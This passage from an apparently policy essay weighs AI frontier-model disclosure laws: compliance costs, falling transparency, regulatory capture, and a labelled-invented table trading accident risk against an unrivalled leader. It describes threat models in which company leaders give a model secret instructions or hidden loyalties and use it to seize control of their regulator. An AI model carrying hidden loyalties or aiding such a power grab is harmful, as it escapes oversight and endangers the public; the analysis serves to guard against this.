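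At a compliance cost of €1 million, the reporting rules would probably not deter even one of the five challengers. In the earlier entry calculation for a €500 million model, that cost deterred only one in 2,000 of the companies that would otherwise have entered. On the same assumptions, deterring one in five would take a cost of €400 million, far above any realistic estimate for the rules.

Fear of stricter rules or of EU fines could make the damage greater than this suggests, while the work that newcomers save by studying published frameworks could make it smaller. The American laws will probably have almost no effect on the number of frontier developers. Small providers in the EU are in more danger, but most are so far from the frontier that losing a few would do little to increase the leaders' power.

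### What outsiders learn about the remaining companies

Outsiders can hold a company accountable only if they can find out what it did, judge it, and impose a consequence. Voluntary disclosure was getting worse before the state laws took effect. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University, and Stanford HAI dates the decline to 2025. Changes in which companies and subjects the index covers may explain some of the fall. Stanford HAI also found that the most capable models were the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models.

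This supports Anthropic's argument that companies would cut back on disclosure unless a law stopped them. But the state laws won't reverse most of the decline, because they don't require developers to publish any of those three facts. They require large developers to explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. These explanations are more useful than a parameter count for judging a company's precautions, but they give outside researchers little help in reproducing the company's results.

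The laws protect less well against developers misusing their own power. Suppose a company's leaders used an unreleased model to plan a campaign that won them control of the agency that regulates them. This would not count as a critical safety incident, because the model would have killed no one and stayed under the leaders' control. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the laws define those risks by deaths, injuries and property damage. The laws do not specifically require a developer to disclose who may give orders to its most capable model, or whether anyone has checked it for hidden loyalties.

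A few existing duties are relevant to developers' power, including New York's ownership disclosures, the Illinois audits and California's whistleblower protections. An employee may be the only person who knows that a leader has given a model secret instructions, so the whistleblower protections could matter more than any published document. They would work better if they clearly covered abuses of power as well as physical catastrophes.

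### What companies gain by complying

Compliance can make a company look trustworthy. A developer that files reports regularly will also get to know the officials who supervise it, and the European Commission prefers to begin with informal talks. If the officials depend on the company to explain its technology, they may come to see problems as it does. The R Street Institute warns that companies with this advantage could also win subsidies or loan guarantees.

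Government purchasing could hurt rivals that the law exempts, as could demands from private customers. If a ministry awarded a $100 million contract only to developers with an audited safety framework, an exempt small developer would have to write a framework and have it audited to bid. Governments could reduce the problem by accepting other evidence of safety or by paying for a small bidder's audit.

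These gains are hard to measure, and the leading developers had most of them before the laws existed. They could already hire lobbyists and meet ministers. Reporting rules at least let officials check what developers tell them in those meetings, and officials are in a stronger position when they learn of an incident from a report than when they hear about it informally. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can also now lead to a penalty.

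For catastrophic risks, disclosure therefore probably makes the largest developers more answerable overall, even if it also improves their reputations. The reputational benefit could outweigh the added accountability if agencies collected reports but had neither the staff nor the will to read and question them. A company could then cite its filings as proof of government oversight. The risk is greatest with confidential filings, because journalists and researchers cannot read them either.

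### When fewer developers would be safer

Even if reporting rules did remove a few developers, people would disagree about whether that was bad. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and each of the leader's rivals has a 30% chance of having a model good enough to keep the leader in check. If all these chances are independent, having fewer developers makes a serious accident less likely but makes it more likely that no rival can keep the leader in check.

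| Number of developers | Chance of at least one serious accident in a year | Chance that the leader has no close rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 16.6% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 34.3% |

These invented figures illustrate how the effect of losing one developer depends on how many there are. Going from ten developers to nine changes the chance of an accident and the chance of an unrivalled leader by about two percentage points each. Going from five to four still lowers the chance of an accident by about two points, but raises the chance of an unrivalled leader by ten. If the frontier has about five serious developers, as the evidence on computing suggests, losing one could matter a great deal to anyone who fears domination.

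People most concerned about accidents and misuse can argue that one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. A government with 20 qualified inspectors can assign four to each of five developers, but only one to each of 20. A small group of companies may also find it easier to agree on precautions, and each may face less pressure to skip tests in order to release a model first. On this view, a rule that drives a weak competitor out of the market is acceptable if the remaining ones become safer, and exempting small developers leaves a gap in protection.

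Open-weight models weaken this argument. If a dangerous ability reaches them a few months after it appears in a closed model, removing a small frontier developer only delays misuse. The delay can still be valuable. Open-weight models lag closed ones by six or seven months in hacking ability, which gives software companies time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use a similar model freely. Reducing the number of developers also doesn't make the remaining ones more careful, and the Hugging Face break-in came from one of the largest.

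The best argument for putting domination first is that it would be so hard to undo. A country can recover from many accidents and write better rules afterwards, but a group that had seized power with AI could prevent any correction. Rivals with comparable models could help expose a hidden loyalty, defend institutions against an attack, or give a government another supplier if one company threatened it. Close supervision of a few companies is a poor substitute for such rivals if the companies have captured the supervisor. Such supervision could even make things worse if the government itself wanted to seize power, since it would need only two or three chief executives to cooperate.

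This second view favours keeping the reporting rules for the largest developers, because a company planning to abuse its power would need secrecy most. It also favours keeping small developers' duties light, paying for some of their compliance or computing, and making large developers report who controls their internal models. Both groups can therefore support strict disclosure by the leaders. They disagree about how much to require of a small company that might cause the next accident or become the next check on a leader. They would disagree much more sharply about licensing, which could keep out far more companies.

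Changing the number of developers would not necessarily prevent the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make with little human involvement, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Legislators could add both figures to the reports that large developers already file, at no cost to small ones. Since the danger extends to every industry that uses AI, legislators would eventually need the same figures from banks, retailers and government departments.
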